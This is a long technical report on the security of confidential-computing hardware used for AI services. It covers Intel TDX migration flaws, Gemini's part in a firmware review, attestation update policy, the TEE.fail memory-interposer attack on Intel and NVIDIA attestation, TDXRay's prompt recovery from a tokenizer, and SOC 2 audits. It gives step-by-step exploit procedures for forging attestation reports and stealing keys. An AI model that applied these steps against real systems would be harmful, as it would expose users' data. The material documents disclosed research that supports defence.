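Swidowski and colleagues also excluded attacks that watch which parts of memory a trust domain uses. *TDXdown* used a related method, running a trust domain one instruction at a time, to recover a private signing key. TDXRay, the attack that recovered users' prompts, also relied on a leak of this general kind. Intel (2025) treats physical attacks on the memory connection, such as TEE.fail, as outside TDX's threat model.

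### A forged attestation report

The first flaw described in Microsoft's report came from a circular dependency in the design. A customer can trust a migration TD only if the attestation data is correct, but during migration that data is safe only if the migration TD is trustworthy. Hania and colleagues describe how a hostile operator could exploit this.

1. The operator creates a malicious trust domain and attaches a malicious migration TD to it.
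2. The migration TD gives its encryption key to the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor starts a migration, receives the trust domain's encrypted settings and decrypts them.
4. It replaces the measurements with those of a customer's genuine machine. It also changes the hash that identifies the migration TD to the value the customer expects.
5. It encrypts the settings again and imports them, which it can do on the same server.
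6. The malicious trust domain requests an attestation report. The module signs one with the false measurements, and the customer's server releases its secrets.

The signature in step 6 is genuine, so checking it more carefully would not help. Customers who had turned migration off were also vulnerable. The module checked that a trust domain was migratable when it left a server but not when it arrived, so the attacker could switch off the "migratable" setting on the way. A malicious customer could also have carried out a version of the attack with help from a compromised machine on the cloud provider's network.

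Intel's fix excludes the migration TD's hash from the settings transferred with a trust domain. The new trust domain keeps the hash of the migration TD that the hypervisor attached to it at the destination. If that migration TD is malicious, its hash appears in the attestation report and the customer can reject it. If the operator uses a legitimate migration TD at the destination, it refuses to exchange keys with the malicious one at the source. Intel also made the module check on arrival that the trust domain is migratable.

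The report rates this flaw medium, at 6.0, while a set of missing checks that could cause memory errors in the module scores 7.9. Their underlying ratings differ only in "scope", which records whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. A forged report deceives the customer's server, so a higher score would have been easy to justify.

### A protected machine made debuggable

Exploiting Google's most serious finding, CVE-2025-30513, required only a hostile hypervisor at the destination. The migration TDs could be trustworthy, and the customer's machine could have passed attestation and received its secrets before beginning an ordinary migration.

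Each trust domain has a debug setting. When debugging is on, the hypervisor can read and change everything inside the domain, so customers should reject any domain whose attestation report shows that debugging is on. The attack turned the setting on after the module had checked that it was off.

The hypervisor can give an empty trust domain its settings with a "build" command or by importing them from another server. The module allowed either one as long as the trust domain's state was "uninitialized". Two details made this dangerous. The import took long enough that the module could pause it to let the hypervisor handle an interrupt, and the state stayed "uninitialized" during the pause. The build command stored the debug setting before checking the other values, so if one of those was wrong, the command reported an error but left the new debug setting in place.

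The imported settings filled three 4 KB pages. The second page held almost everything that described the customer's machine, including the debug setting, and the third held only processor identifiers. Swidowski and colleagues carried out the attack as follows.

1. The hypervisor sends a flood of interrupts to the processor core that will do the import.
2. It starts the import. The module checks that the machine is migratable and that debugging is off, stores these settings and pauses after the second page.
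3. The hypervisor calls the build command with debugging on and a deliberately invalid value in a later field. The module stores the debug setting, notices the invalid value and returns an error.
4. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module reads the third page, which doesn't contain the debug setting, and reports success.
5. The hypervisor asks for the key that decrypts the incoming data. The module supplies it because the trust domain now allows debugging.

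This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The module checked the setting in step 2 and used it in step 5, and the attacker changed it in between. The check in step 2 was probably the one Intel added after Microsoft's review.

As a side effect of the attack, the build command set the number of virtual processors to zero, so the imported copy could not run normally. However, the attacker could use the decrypted data to build another trust domain, or cancel the migration and use stolen passwords against the original machine. The attack could also take place on a single server, where the operator could start a migration, never finish it, and keep reading the customer's memory while the machine continued to run.

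Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state called START_IMPORT. The trust domain enters this state as soon as an import begins, and the module then rejects the build command. The fix doesn't make the build command undo its changes after an error. Google found that the same failure to undo changes could leave invalid data in a list of performance monitoring events. That bug was harmless, and Intel plans to correct it in a later release.

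### Why an earlier review had not found it

Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, Intel added 34,862 lines of code to the module, of which 8,034 define settings and other tables. Google couldn't have found the flaw in its first review because the version it reviewed did not have live migration. Microsoft missed the flaw even though its scope included all the code added after version 1.0.

The copy Microsoft reviewed may not have contained the flaw in the same form, because Intel later changed the import code. If it did, the flaw would have been easy to overlook, because the build and import commands each look reasonable when read separately and are dangerous only when one interrupts the other. Google listed 97 functions to examine. Checking what happens when any function follows any other would mean considering 97 × 96, or 9,312, cases instead of 97.

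A table of the commands that the module allows in each state makes this search much smaller. Swidowski and colleagues wrote scripts to extract one. Their table lists only seven commands for an uninitialized trust domain, including import, so a reviewer who asked what else the hypervisor could do during a paused import would have had six others to try.

Time was also limited. Microsoft's four-month review covered two other new features, the loaders, and most of the older code. A reviewer who spent all of the roughly 85 working days on the added code alone would have had to read about 410 lines a day.

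The difference in tools probably mattered less than it seems. TDXplore made it easy to pause a migration and send an unexpected command, and Google used it to prove that the attack worked. But the error was in the module's logic, so Microsoft could probably have reproduced it in Cornelius if someone had thought to combine those two steps.

A safer programming language would not have prevented this flaw either. Swidowski and colleagues recommend rewriting the module in Rust, which blocks most memory errors and would have helped with several of their other findings. But Aktas and colleagues classed only two of the ten flaws they found as memory errors. Logical errors caused the forged attestation report and the debuggable machine.

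Google's more useful suggestion is to let operators switch off whole features and have the attestation report show this. Microsoft's forgery attack worked even against customers who did not use migration, because the migration code was still present and a hostile hypervisor could call it. If the report showed whether migration was switched off, those customers could refuse any server on which the code was active.

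The third review didn't find every vulnerability. Intel (2026) published another advisory about the TDX module on 11 August 2026, again rated high overall. The vulnerabilities it lists include an authentication error, CVE-2026-20885.

### What the language model found

Google used its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the third review. The model's clearest success was with Spectre flaws, which allow a kind of transient execution attack. In this attack, an attacker can sometimes make the processor briefly read forbidden memory before a safety check finishes, then work out the contents from traces left in the processor's cache.

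The team gave Gemini the source code and specification for one function at a time and asked it to find places where an attacker's input could cause this. A faster Gemini model then summarised the answers. Each of the 97 functions took about three minutes. The whole search took five hours and produced about 200 reports. The engineers then spent three days removing duplicates and mistakes, which left 16 distinct cases.

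| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real weakness that Intel had already repaired | 9 |
| New weakness that Intel accepted | 5 |
| Exploitable only on a different kind of processor | 2 |

Intel assigned three CVE numbers to the five new cases. Gemini therefore contributed to three of the review's five confirmed vulnerabilities, although these were the three with the lowest score, 4.1. Only about one report in 40 led to a new weakness, but three days of checking is little work for three vulnerabilities in firmware that two expert teams had already examined. The nine repaired cases are also encouraging because they show that the model could recognise real flaws, though they don't show how many it missed.

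Gemini was less effective at finding ordinary memory errors. It produced convincing reports that took experts a long time to check, and it sometimes overlooked a safety check on the line just before the supposed error. The engineers found that the model rarely revised its conclusions within a conversation, so they had a fresh session review each report. Gemini also had trouble with TDX's unusual threat model. For example, it would report that the hypervisor could damage its own memory, which is not a flaw because the hypervisor already controls that memory.

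The source code alone slightly exceeded the million tokens (pieces of text) that Gemini could process at once, so the team had to divide it up. This made it harder for the model to detect problems that involved several functions. Swidowski and colleagues do not credit Gemini with finding CVE-2025-30513.

In another case, an engineer comparing versions 1.0 and 1.5 noticed that Intel had corrected a line telling the compiler which processor registers a piece of code would change. The correction was incomplete, and Gemini helped find similar omissions in about a dozen other places. None caused a problem in the finished program, but a future change to the compiler could have turned some into memory errors.

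These results come from a 2025 model and probably understate what newer ones can do. Google did not let Gemini test its own reports on the TDX server, partly because TDXplore was not ready in time. An agent that could run each suspected attack would spare engineers much of the checking that took so long. Valamehr quotes Intel engineer Simon Johnson as saying the company is considering how to use many of these techniques itself.

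### How a repair reaches customers

Intel delivered repaired modules between September and December 2025 and kept the flaws secret until 10 February 2026. Cloud providers needed several months to test the new module, because a fault in it could disrupt every trust domain on a server. Intel (2026) then published an advisory with an overall rating of high.

Each component that TDX relies on has a security version number, Intel's counterpart to AMD's patch level. Intel raises this number only when it fixes a security flaw, and then begins a process called TCB recovery, in which it publishes signed data listing the versions it considers current. The hardware will not load a lower version than the one already running. The attestation report includes the server's version numbers, and the customer's verifier, the program that checks the report, compares them with Intel's list.

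Intel publishes each new list immediately for verifiers that request "early" data, but waits 12 months before giving it to those that request "standard" data. Intel has warned its customers that verifiers receive the standard data by default. The recovery for Google's findings began on 10 February 2026, so verifiers that use the default will not receive the new list until 10 February 2027.

The table shows the effect for a server with a fourth-generation Xeon processor, assuming its other components are up to date. Version 1.5.16 of the module meets the requirements of the previous recovery, and version 1.5.24 contains the fixes.

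| Module on the server | Result with "standard" data before 10 February 2027 | Result with "early" data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5.16 | Up to date | Out of date |
| 1.5.24 | Up to date | Up to date |

A customer who relies on the default could therefore send secrets, without any warning, to a server with a publicly documented flaw a year after a working attack was published. Meta's app accepted outdated AMD firmware because of a programming mistake, but here the customer's software would be following Intel's default.

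Intel says such grace periods are needed because immediate enforcement could cut off many users whose operators had not yet updated their servers. This is a reasonable concern for minor flaws, but a year is a long time to leave a complete compromise unmarked. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, applies new lists immediately, so two customers could get different answers about the same server. For customers who need to keep working during an update, Intel advises accepting an outdated server only "within well-defined limits", which customers have to set themselves.

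Customers had a simpler defence against CVE-2025-30513. The attack worked only on migratable machines, and customers could check the attestation report to see whether theirs was migratable. Google had never enabled live migration for its customers, so none of them were exposed. Google also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the other four vulnerabilities against its customers.

Customers who do want migration have to check more than the first server's firmware version. The migration TD follows a policy that sets the oldest firmware a destination may run, and a policy that allows firmware that is too old could permit a move to a vulnerable server. TDX does not enforce rules about this policy or verify who wrote the migration TD. It only records both in the attestation report, so the customer has to review them.

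The module doesn't notify a trust domain when it has moved to another server or when the operator has updated the firmware beneath it, so even a careful customer has to decide when to request a new attestation report. Until then, the customer may be relying on a report about a server that the trust domain has already left.

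## TEE.fail: physical attacks on memory and the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs

Intel fixed the live migration flaws with a new TDX module, but it can't fix the circuit that encrypts a server's memory that way, because the circuit is part of the processor. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could exploit a weakness in this circuit to steal the key that the server's attestation reports depend on. They then ran AI software on an unprotected machine that passed NVIDIA's attestation.

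### Reading encrypted memory without the key

The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. In both TDX and SEV-SNP, the ciphertext C depends on a secret key K, the physical address a and the data P:

C = E(K, a, P).

The encryption uses the memory address as an input, so the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But the key stays the same while a virtual machine runs, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

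Suppose a program stores the answers to four yes-or-no questions, one after another, at a single address.

| Write | Answer | Ciphertext under deterministic encryption | Ciphertext if a counter changes at every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9F | 9F |
| 2 | no | 3C | D1 |
| 3 | yes | 9F | 47 |
| 4 | yes | 9F | B8 |

Someone who sees only the third column can't decrypt anything, but can tell that answers 1, 3 and 4 are the same. If they asked the first question themselves and know the answer was yes, they can read all four. The last column has no such pattern.

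Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, and an attacker can't catalogue every possible 16-byte value. The method works when a program chooses among a few values, as signing software often does. The software splits a secret number into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a small table, which has only 16 entries if the pieces are four bits long. An attacker who can recognise the entries' ciphertexts learns the secret number four bits at a time. In the common ECDSA signature scheme, that number is enough to calculate the private key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching a single signature.

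Intel used a stronger design in the PC version of SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs. Its encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write, as Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor*. Intel dropped this on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. AI needs more than 512 MB, since even a small model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

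### Forged reports from an up-to-date machine

The researchers' device, called an interposer, sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tools a hobbyist might own. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a cloud operator already has.

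The researchers tested the device on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server and an AMD Zen 5 server. On the Intel machine, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single program that holds the server's provisioning certification key. The researchers extracted this key from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", so the owner had no patch left to install. With it, they could sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer.

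A client would find nothing wrong with such a report. The attacker fills in every field and signs with a genuine key, so the certificates lead to Intel, the measurement is on the approved list, the patch level is current and the nonce is fresh.

Stealing this certification key is worse than breaking into one server, which would handle only a small share of the requests in a service like WhatsApp's. With the key, an attacker can certify any number of fake machines as genuine, but must also be able to direct traffic to them.

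The AMD result is narrower. AMD's Zen 5 chips have a feature that stops the hypervisor from seeing a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, but the interposer reads the same data from the wires. The researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected machine. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker could steal secrets from an AMD virtual machine, but not that they could forge AMD's attestation reports.

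Two related attacks came shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025, recorded traffic to older DDR4 memory and produced a key for forging SGX reports in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Battering RAM, from a different team, redirects memory addresses so that two of them lead to the same location. Its interposer evades a server's startup check for such duplicates. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that both earlier attacks affect only third-generation Xeons, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the platforms that TEE.fail affects.

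### How a GPU's attestation depends on the CPU

An NVIDIA GPU can run a confidential service only as an extension of a CVM on an Intel or AMD processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how an H100 connects to the CVM.

1. NVIDIA's driver, inside the CVM, agrees on a shared secret with a control processor on the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from it, each for a different kind of traffic.
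2. A verification program, also inside the CVM, fetches the GPU's certificates, follows them to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
3. The GPU signs a report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip. The report contains 64 records that measure its firmware and configuration.
4. The verification program compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA. If they match, the CVM can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and send it work.

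The driver and the verification program both run inside the CVM, so a remote user must check that the CVM is genuine before relying on its report about the GPU.

The security company CENSUS tested this arrangement on Google Cloud, using TDX and H100. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) notes that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the key exchange in step 1 while the GPU still produced a valid report, so the customer has to check the driver through the CVM's measurements.

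TEE.fail exploits this dependence. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to forge an attestation for a CVM that did not exist, then presented an NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. They tried this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without hardware protection.

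TEE.fail used a genuine GPU report, so it did not need to break NVIDIA's cryptography. An honest CVM would have requested a report from its own GPU. Fixing the H100's firmware would not stop this attack, because the false information comes from the Intel side.

### What outsiders could establish about the H100

NVIDIA publishes its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but keeps the GPU's firmware and much of its other software closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to infer how the system worked by modifying the open parts, intercepting messages and reading NVIDIA's patents. They examined six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU, all of which cross memory or wiring that the host can observe.

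| Traffic | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but an attacker can read and alter the queue positions |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted, but timing may reveal the size |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when one occurs |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Mostly encrypted, with some exposed queue data during setup |
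| Erasing GPU memory | Commands signed but readable, and completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, which carries users' data, model weights and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first five rows list real weaknesses, but the researchers did not obtain a user's data through any of them. For example, an attacker who changes queue positions might make the GPU repeat or skip a command, but could not read or rewrite it. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed fields.

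The last row matters most to a customer, because prompts and weights travel by that route. The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys from the driver, but could not see everything CUDA did with them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) later moved 8.25 GiB of data from a newer GPU to the CVM and recorded 8.44 GiB passing through OpenSSL's decryption function. This is good evidence that NVIDIA encrypts bulk data, but it doesn't show how CUDA protects the smaller messages that start each program.

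Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall that is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers from the host. They read all 4.2 million positions in the register space and found that 7.94% returned a value with confidential mode off, compared with only 1,042 positions (about 0.02%) with it on. The firewall works, but NVIDIA does not document what most of the registers that remain readable do, so nobody outside the company can say whether they are all harmless.

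CENSUS met similar limits. It could match a measurement of Google's virtual firmware but could not read the source code, and it found no way to rebuild Intel's TDX module and compare the result. Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the testers had to link the two checks themselves. A newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed their virtual machine, which is a problem for customers who want to install security fixes promptly.

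In the same evaluation, CENSUS warned that Intel can derive each server's certification key and could therefore sign a false report. CENSUS considered this unlikely and described the private half of the key as accessible only to Intel. Six months later, Chuang and colleagues showed that others could access it too.

### Encrypted links on Blackwell

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink. On the H100 generation, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and each GPU but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. An attacker who could tap those links or their switches might read or change parts of the calculation.

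The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured the overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs by running the same work with it turned on and off.

| Work | Slowdown with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering prompts on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Answering prompts on eight GPUs | About 3% |
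| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Poorly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its performance. Training slows down more because the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data. These figures weaken the old argument that protection is too slow for production use, though they come from a company in the confidential computing business. The study assumes the system is secure and does not test whether the encryption can be broken.

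It also describes the data as encrypted "in GPU memory", which doesn't fit Gu and colleagues' account of the H100. They explain that a GPU needs readable data in its own memory to compute, and Asad and Grunseid's detailed list of encrypted connections doesn't include that memory. On the H100, the firewall and the packaging protect the data. The memory chips sit inside the same sealed package as the processor, where a probe would probably destroy them, whereas a server's main memory comes in removable modules.

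Encrypted NVLink does not stop TEE.fail. The benchmark server had Xeon 6 processors, which are on Intel's list of affected platforms. Someone who forged that server's TDX report could claim to have eight properly encrypted GPUs without owning any.

### TDXRay: recovering prompts from software alone

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a side-channel attack that a hostile operator can carry out on a TDX virtual machine using only software on the host, without opening the server. The host can't read the virtual machine's memory, but it manages that memory and shares the processor's cache, so it can work out which parts the virtual machine is using. The researchers found four ways to observe this and combined them to track memory use in 64-byte steps.

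They applied the method to the tokenizer of llama.cpp, the inference engine whose memory flaws Cyera reported. The tokenizer looks up each piece of a prompt in a table, so its memory use reveals the text.

1. The attacker sends prompts of their own and notes which parts of memory the tokenizer uses. For Llama 3.2, finding all 128,256 entries took about six hours. The result stays valid until the program restarts.
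2. When a user sends a prompt, the attacker records the tokenizer's memory use once.
3. The attacker converts the record back into text. A second language model can remove the leftover fragments.

The team tested the last two steps on 500 questions from a public dataset and on 500 invented personal profiles.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between the recovered and original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
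| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The similarity score is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and n is the length of the longer text. Two wrong characters in a 40-character question would give a score of 95%. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma, delays that a user would hardly notice.

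The experimental setup was simpler than a commercial service. The virtual machine had one processor core and ran the model on the CPU, and the 500-prompt tests assumed that the attacker had already mapped the table. A busy server that tokenizes many users' prompts at once would probably produce a record that is harder to interpret. Adding a GPU would not stop the attack, because services normally tokenize on the CPU. Nor would encrypting the weights, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary, which is public for most models.

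Software can close this leak by making every lookup access memory in a pattern that does not depend on the text. Hornetz and colleagues built such a tokenizer and judged the slowdown acceptable. As a compromise, they limited the length of table entries. A 32-byte limit excluded 3,976 of Llama's entries, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of text. *OTRO* (2026) applies the same idea with a different technique for hiding memory access. The virtual machine could also monitor for the unusually high rate of memory interruptions that the attack causes.

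TDXRay makes one of the WhatsApp audit ratings look too low. Trail of Bits had rated the tokenizer leak informational without attempting the attack, but TDXRay shows that the leak is large enough to reveal almost everything a user writes. TDXRay relies on features specific to Intel, so it doesn't prove that the attack works on WhatsApp's AMD servers. According to their website, Hornetz and colleagues told Meta, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings in November 2025.

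### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results. Intel responded to TEE.fail by restating that such physical attacks are out of scope. In its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise announces no plans for a mitigation and refers to the SEV-SNP threat model. In its *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replies that developers can prevent that attack in software by following Intel's side-channel guidance.

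The chip makers have a reasonable case, since they published these limits in advance and stronger memory encryption would reduce performance or capacity that customers want. Chuang and colleagues accept that server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but they object to how people use the technology. Many services adopt it so that users don't have to trust the operator, and some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if its attestation passes. Every participant in such a network has the physical access that the chip maker assumed an attacker would lack.

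In NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may have physical access to the host, read its memory and remove the GPU. The model excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip package. NVIDIA relies on the CPU to protect the host's memory, but Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude the physical attack that TEE.fail used against that memory. A customer who read only NVIDIA's threat model could therefore wrongly believe that the combined system protects against this attack.

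Intel's reply to TDXRay is weaker. Intel is right that careful programming prevents the leak, but the companies that run language models mostly use third-party tokenizers written for speed. A developer who has to rewrite every component that handles secrets loses much of the convenience of a CVM, and users can't learn from attestation whether the developer has done so.

### The WhatsApp auditors' advice in hindsight

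Both WhatsApp audits took place before TEE.fail, and both firms considered physical attacks. NCC Group judged them improbable if the client checks the identity of each device. In finding TOB-WAPI-10, Trail of Bits asked for controls on which processors Meta enrols and for measures that would make tampering evident.

WhatsApp's app did not meet NCC Group's condition when the audits ended, so an attacker could use their own chip. They could fit an interposer at home and practise on the genuine WhatsApp image. They would still need a position inside Meta's network and would have to extract each connection's key before the phone timed out. Nobody has demonstrated this attack against WhatsApp, and Chuang and colleagues don't state in their summary how long the AMD extraction took.

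Attacking an older AMD chip might be easier. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. An attacker who did this to a second-hand Milan server could sign false reports without an interposer and without having to beat the handshake's time limit. The app would have to reject the chip, either because of its age or because Meta had never enrolled it.

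If Meta did check device identities, NCC Group's judgment would hold up well for outsiders but less well for Meta's own engineers, whom the WhatsApp threat model also covers. An identity check would not stop these engineers, because the chip really is Meta's, and TEE.fail has reduced the cost of the equipment from a large capital purchase to a few weeks of their wages at most. They would still have to open a server and fit a device to a memory slot, which seals, cameras and tamper switches are well suited to catching. The second half of Trail of Bits' advice therefore addresses the insiders whom NCC Group's condition does not cover.

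### Proving who holds the machine

After TEE.fail, several services began checking where a machine is or who owns it. The simplest method is a list of approved processors. Every server chip with TDX or SEV-SNP has a unique identifier, which appears in the manufacturer's certificates or the signed report. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a version in which the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for its chip. A client first checks the attestation report, then looks for the organisation's certificate and compares the two identifiers. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

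Checking that a trusted organisation has vouched for the chip stops the version of TEE.fail in which attackers use their own server. They can steal that server's key and forge any measurement, but Intel's certificate for the key still identifies the chip it came from, so the check fails. The same check helps against relay attacks on attested connections, because an attacker would need a private key from a machine that such an organisation has vouched for.

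Sakurai compares this scheme with several others. The table shows four of them alongside TEE Anchor.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Drawback, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Meant for cloud providers, and covers only AMD chips |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel chips |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a security module called a TPM | Attackers can target the TPM, and each TPM signature takes 300–550 milliseconds |
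| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration is expensive and may need witnesses on site |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Clients must trust that organisation's physical security |

The third scheme comes from *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The Alliance's voting, which Sakurai presents as a burden, addresses a problem that TEE Anchor leaves open. If Meta vouches for its own servers, a user who doubts Meta is protected only from strangers with hostile hardware. Witnesses from other organisations could at least confirm that a chip was in a particular data centre on the day they visited. Apple's approach for its servers at Google falls between the two, because Apple keeps the ledger of hardware while Google holds the machines.

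None of these schemes controls what the host's software does. The operator of an approved machine in a guarded building can still run TDXRay, and an administrator may be able to extract the secret from a Milan chip without physical access. Sakurai's threat model also excludes hardware tampered with before delivery and insiders with physical access to the organisation's machines.

A certificate for a chip doesn't prove that the work is running on that chip. An engineer could fit an interposer to an enrolled Intel server for one night, copy its certification key and remove the interposer. Reports forged with that key on any other computer would carry the approved identifier and match the organisation's certificate. They would keep passing verification until the organisation noticed the theft and revoked the certificate, or until clients demanded a newer firmware version than the stolen key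 covers.

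## SOC 2 reports and certificates: what customers receive

Outsiders can read two detailed technical audits of WhatsApp's private AI service, but few AI suppliers offer anything similar. A business considering an AI service usually gets a SOC 2 report, one or two ISO certificates, and perhaps the summary of a penetration test. These documents mostly cover how the supplier runs its company and contain little about the model or the hardware it runs on.

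In March 2026, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), written by an anonymous customer of the compliance start-up Delve, accused the company of mass-producing unreliable SOC 2 reports. Five days later, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular AI tool whose maker had reportedly obtained its certifications through Delve. The maker traces the attack to a different cause, though many readers connected the two events.

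### What each document covers

| Document | Who issues it | What the issuer examines | Period | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Licensed accounting firm | Design of the supplier's controls | One date | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Licensed accounting firm | Design, plus samples of evidence that the controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
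| ISO 27001 certificate | Certification body | The system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly check visits | Anyone, though the audit report stays private |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Certification body | The system for managing AI | Three years, with yearly check visits | Anyone, though the audit report stays private |
| Penetration-test summary | Security firm | Whatever the client asked it to attack | Days or weeks | Customers who ask |

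The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the SOC 2 criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Most suppliers start with security and add others if customers want them. The supplier then writes its own list of controls (the procedures it uses to meet the criteria), and the auditor tests them. Customers should check which categories the auditor tested. According to deepdelver, the client in one leaked report claimed all five in its description of itself, but the auditor had tested only security.

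A SOC 2 auditor issues a report, not a certificate, though suppliers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". In Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and whether its controls were well designed and worked. The opinion provides "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. A report can also cover a short period. One published by the materials-engineering company QuesTek (2025) covers three months, from November 2023 to February 2024.

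ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. The certification body interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match and corrects its mistakes. The customer normally receives a one-page certificate. Its most important line is the scope, because the certificate may cover only one office or product. A careful customer also asks for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted and those it has left out.

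ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A certified company must, for example, assess how its AI systems could affect people and decide who is responsible for those systems. The standard doesn't set a minimum test score for models, so a supplier whose agent sometimes obeys injected instructions can still hold the certificate if the supplier has a sound process for managing that risk.

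A penetration-test summary may contain the most technical evidence of the five, but it has no standard form. Some suppliers also use the term "penetration test" loosely. The security page that Delve generated for deepdelver's customers listed a penetration test, although the company had only run an automated vulnerability scan.

A SOC 2 auditor examines a trusted execution environment (TEE) only if the supplier has listed a control that concerns it. Most AI services run on rented servers, and the supplier's report can leave out the cloud provider's controls and refer to the provider's own SOC 2 report. The locks and cameras that protect the memory modules from an attack such as TEE.fail would then be covered in that second report, which the customer has to request separately. Accountants call a SOC 2 examination an "attestation engagement", but it produces an accountant's signed opinion,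 not an attestation signed by a chip.

### One control, from rule to exception

Suppose a supplier lists a control that requires it to securely delete a customer's data from all its systems when the customer leaves, and its contracts allow 30 days for this. (The control appears in the leaked reports, but the deadline and the numbers below are invented.) A Type 2 auditor would test the control roughly as follows.

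1. The auditor asks for a list of every customer who left during the period, and compares it with billing records to check that it is complete. There are 40.
2. The auditor picks ten of them. The supplier does not get to choose.
3. For each of the ten, the auditor asks for the deletion ticket and the database log, and compares their dates with the end of the contract.
4. Nine deletions took less than 30 days and one took 52. The auditor records an exception: the supplier missed the deadline for one of ten sampled customers.
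5. The auditor decides whether the supplier still meets the criterion. The supplier can explain the delay in a section at the end of the report.

One exception rarely changes the overall opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion will miss it. The public reports from QuesTek and the software company Mango (2024) both end with management's responses to exceptions, and those pages are a good place to start reading. In Mango's report, they come after about a hundred pages of controls and tests.

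A sample can also miss a problem entirely. If the supplier had deleted four of the 40 customers' data late, the chance that a sample of ten would include none of the four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

The test also covers less than a customer might assume. A supplier that had trained a model on a customer's documents could delete every record on time and still have a model whose weights reflect those documents. The auditor would examine that only if the supplier had written a control about training data.

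### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar audits, and says it has more than 1,700 customers. The allegations rest on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to draft reports. deepdelver, whose employer was a customer, counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, 259 of them Type 2. In 493 of the 494 reports, the section where each company is supposed to describe its own system contained the same sentence about scanning devices.

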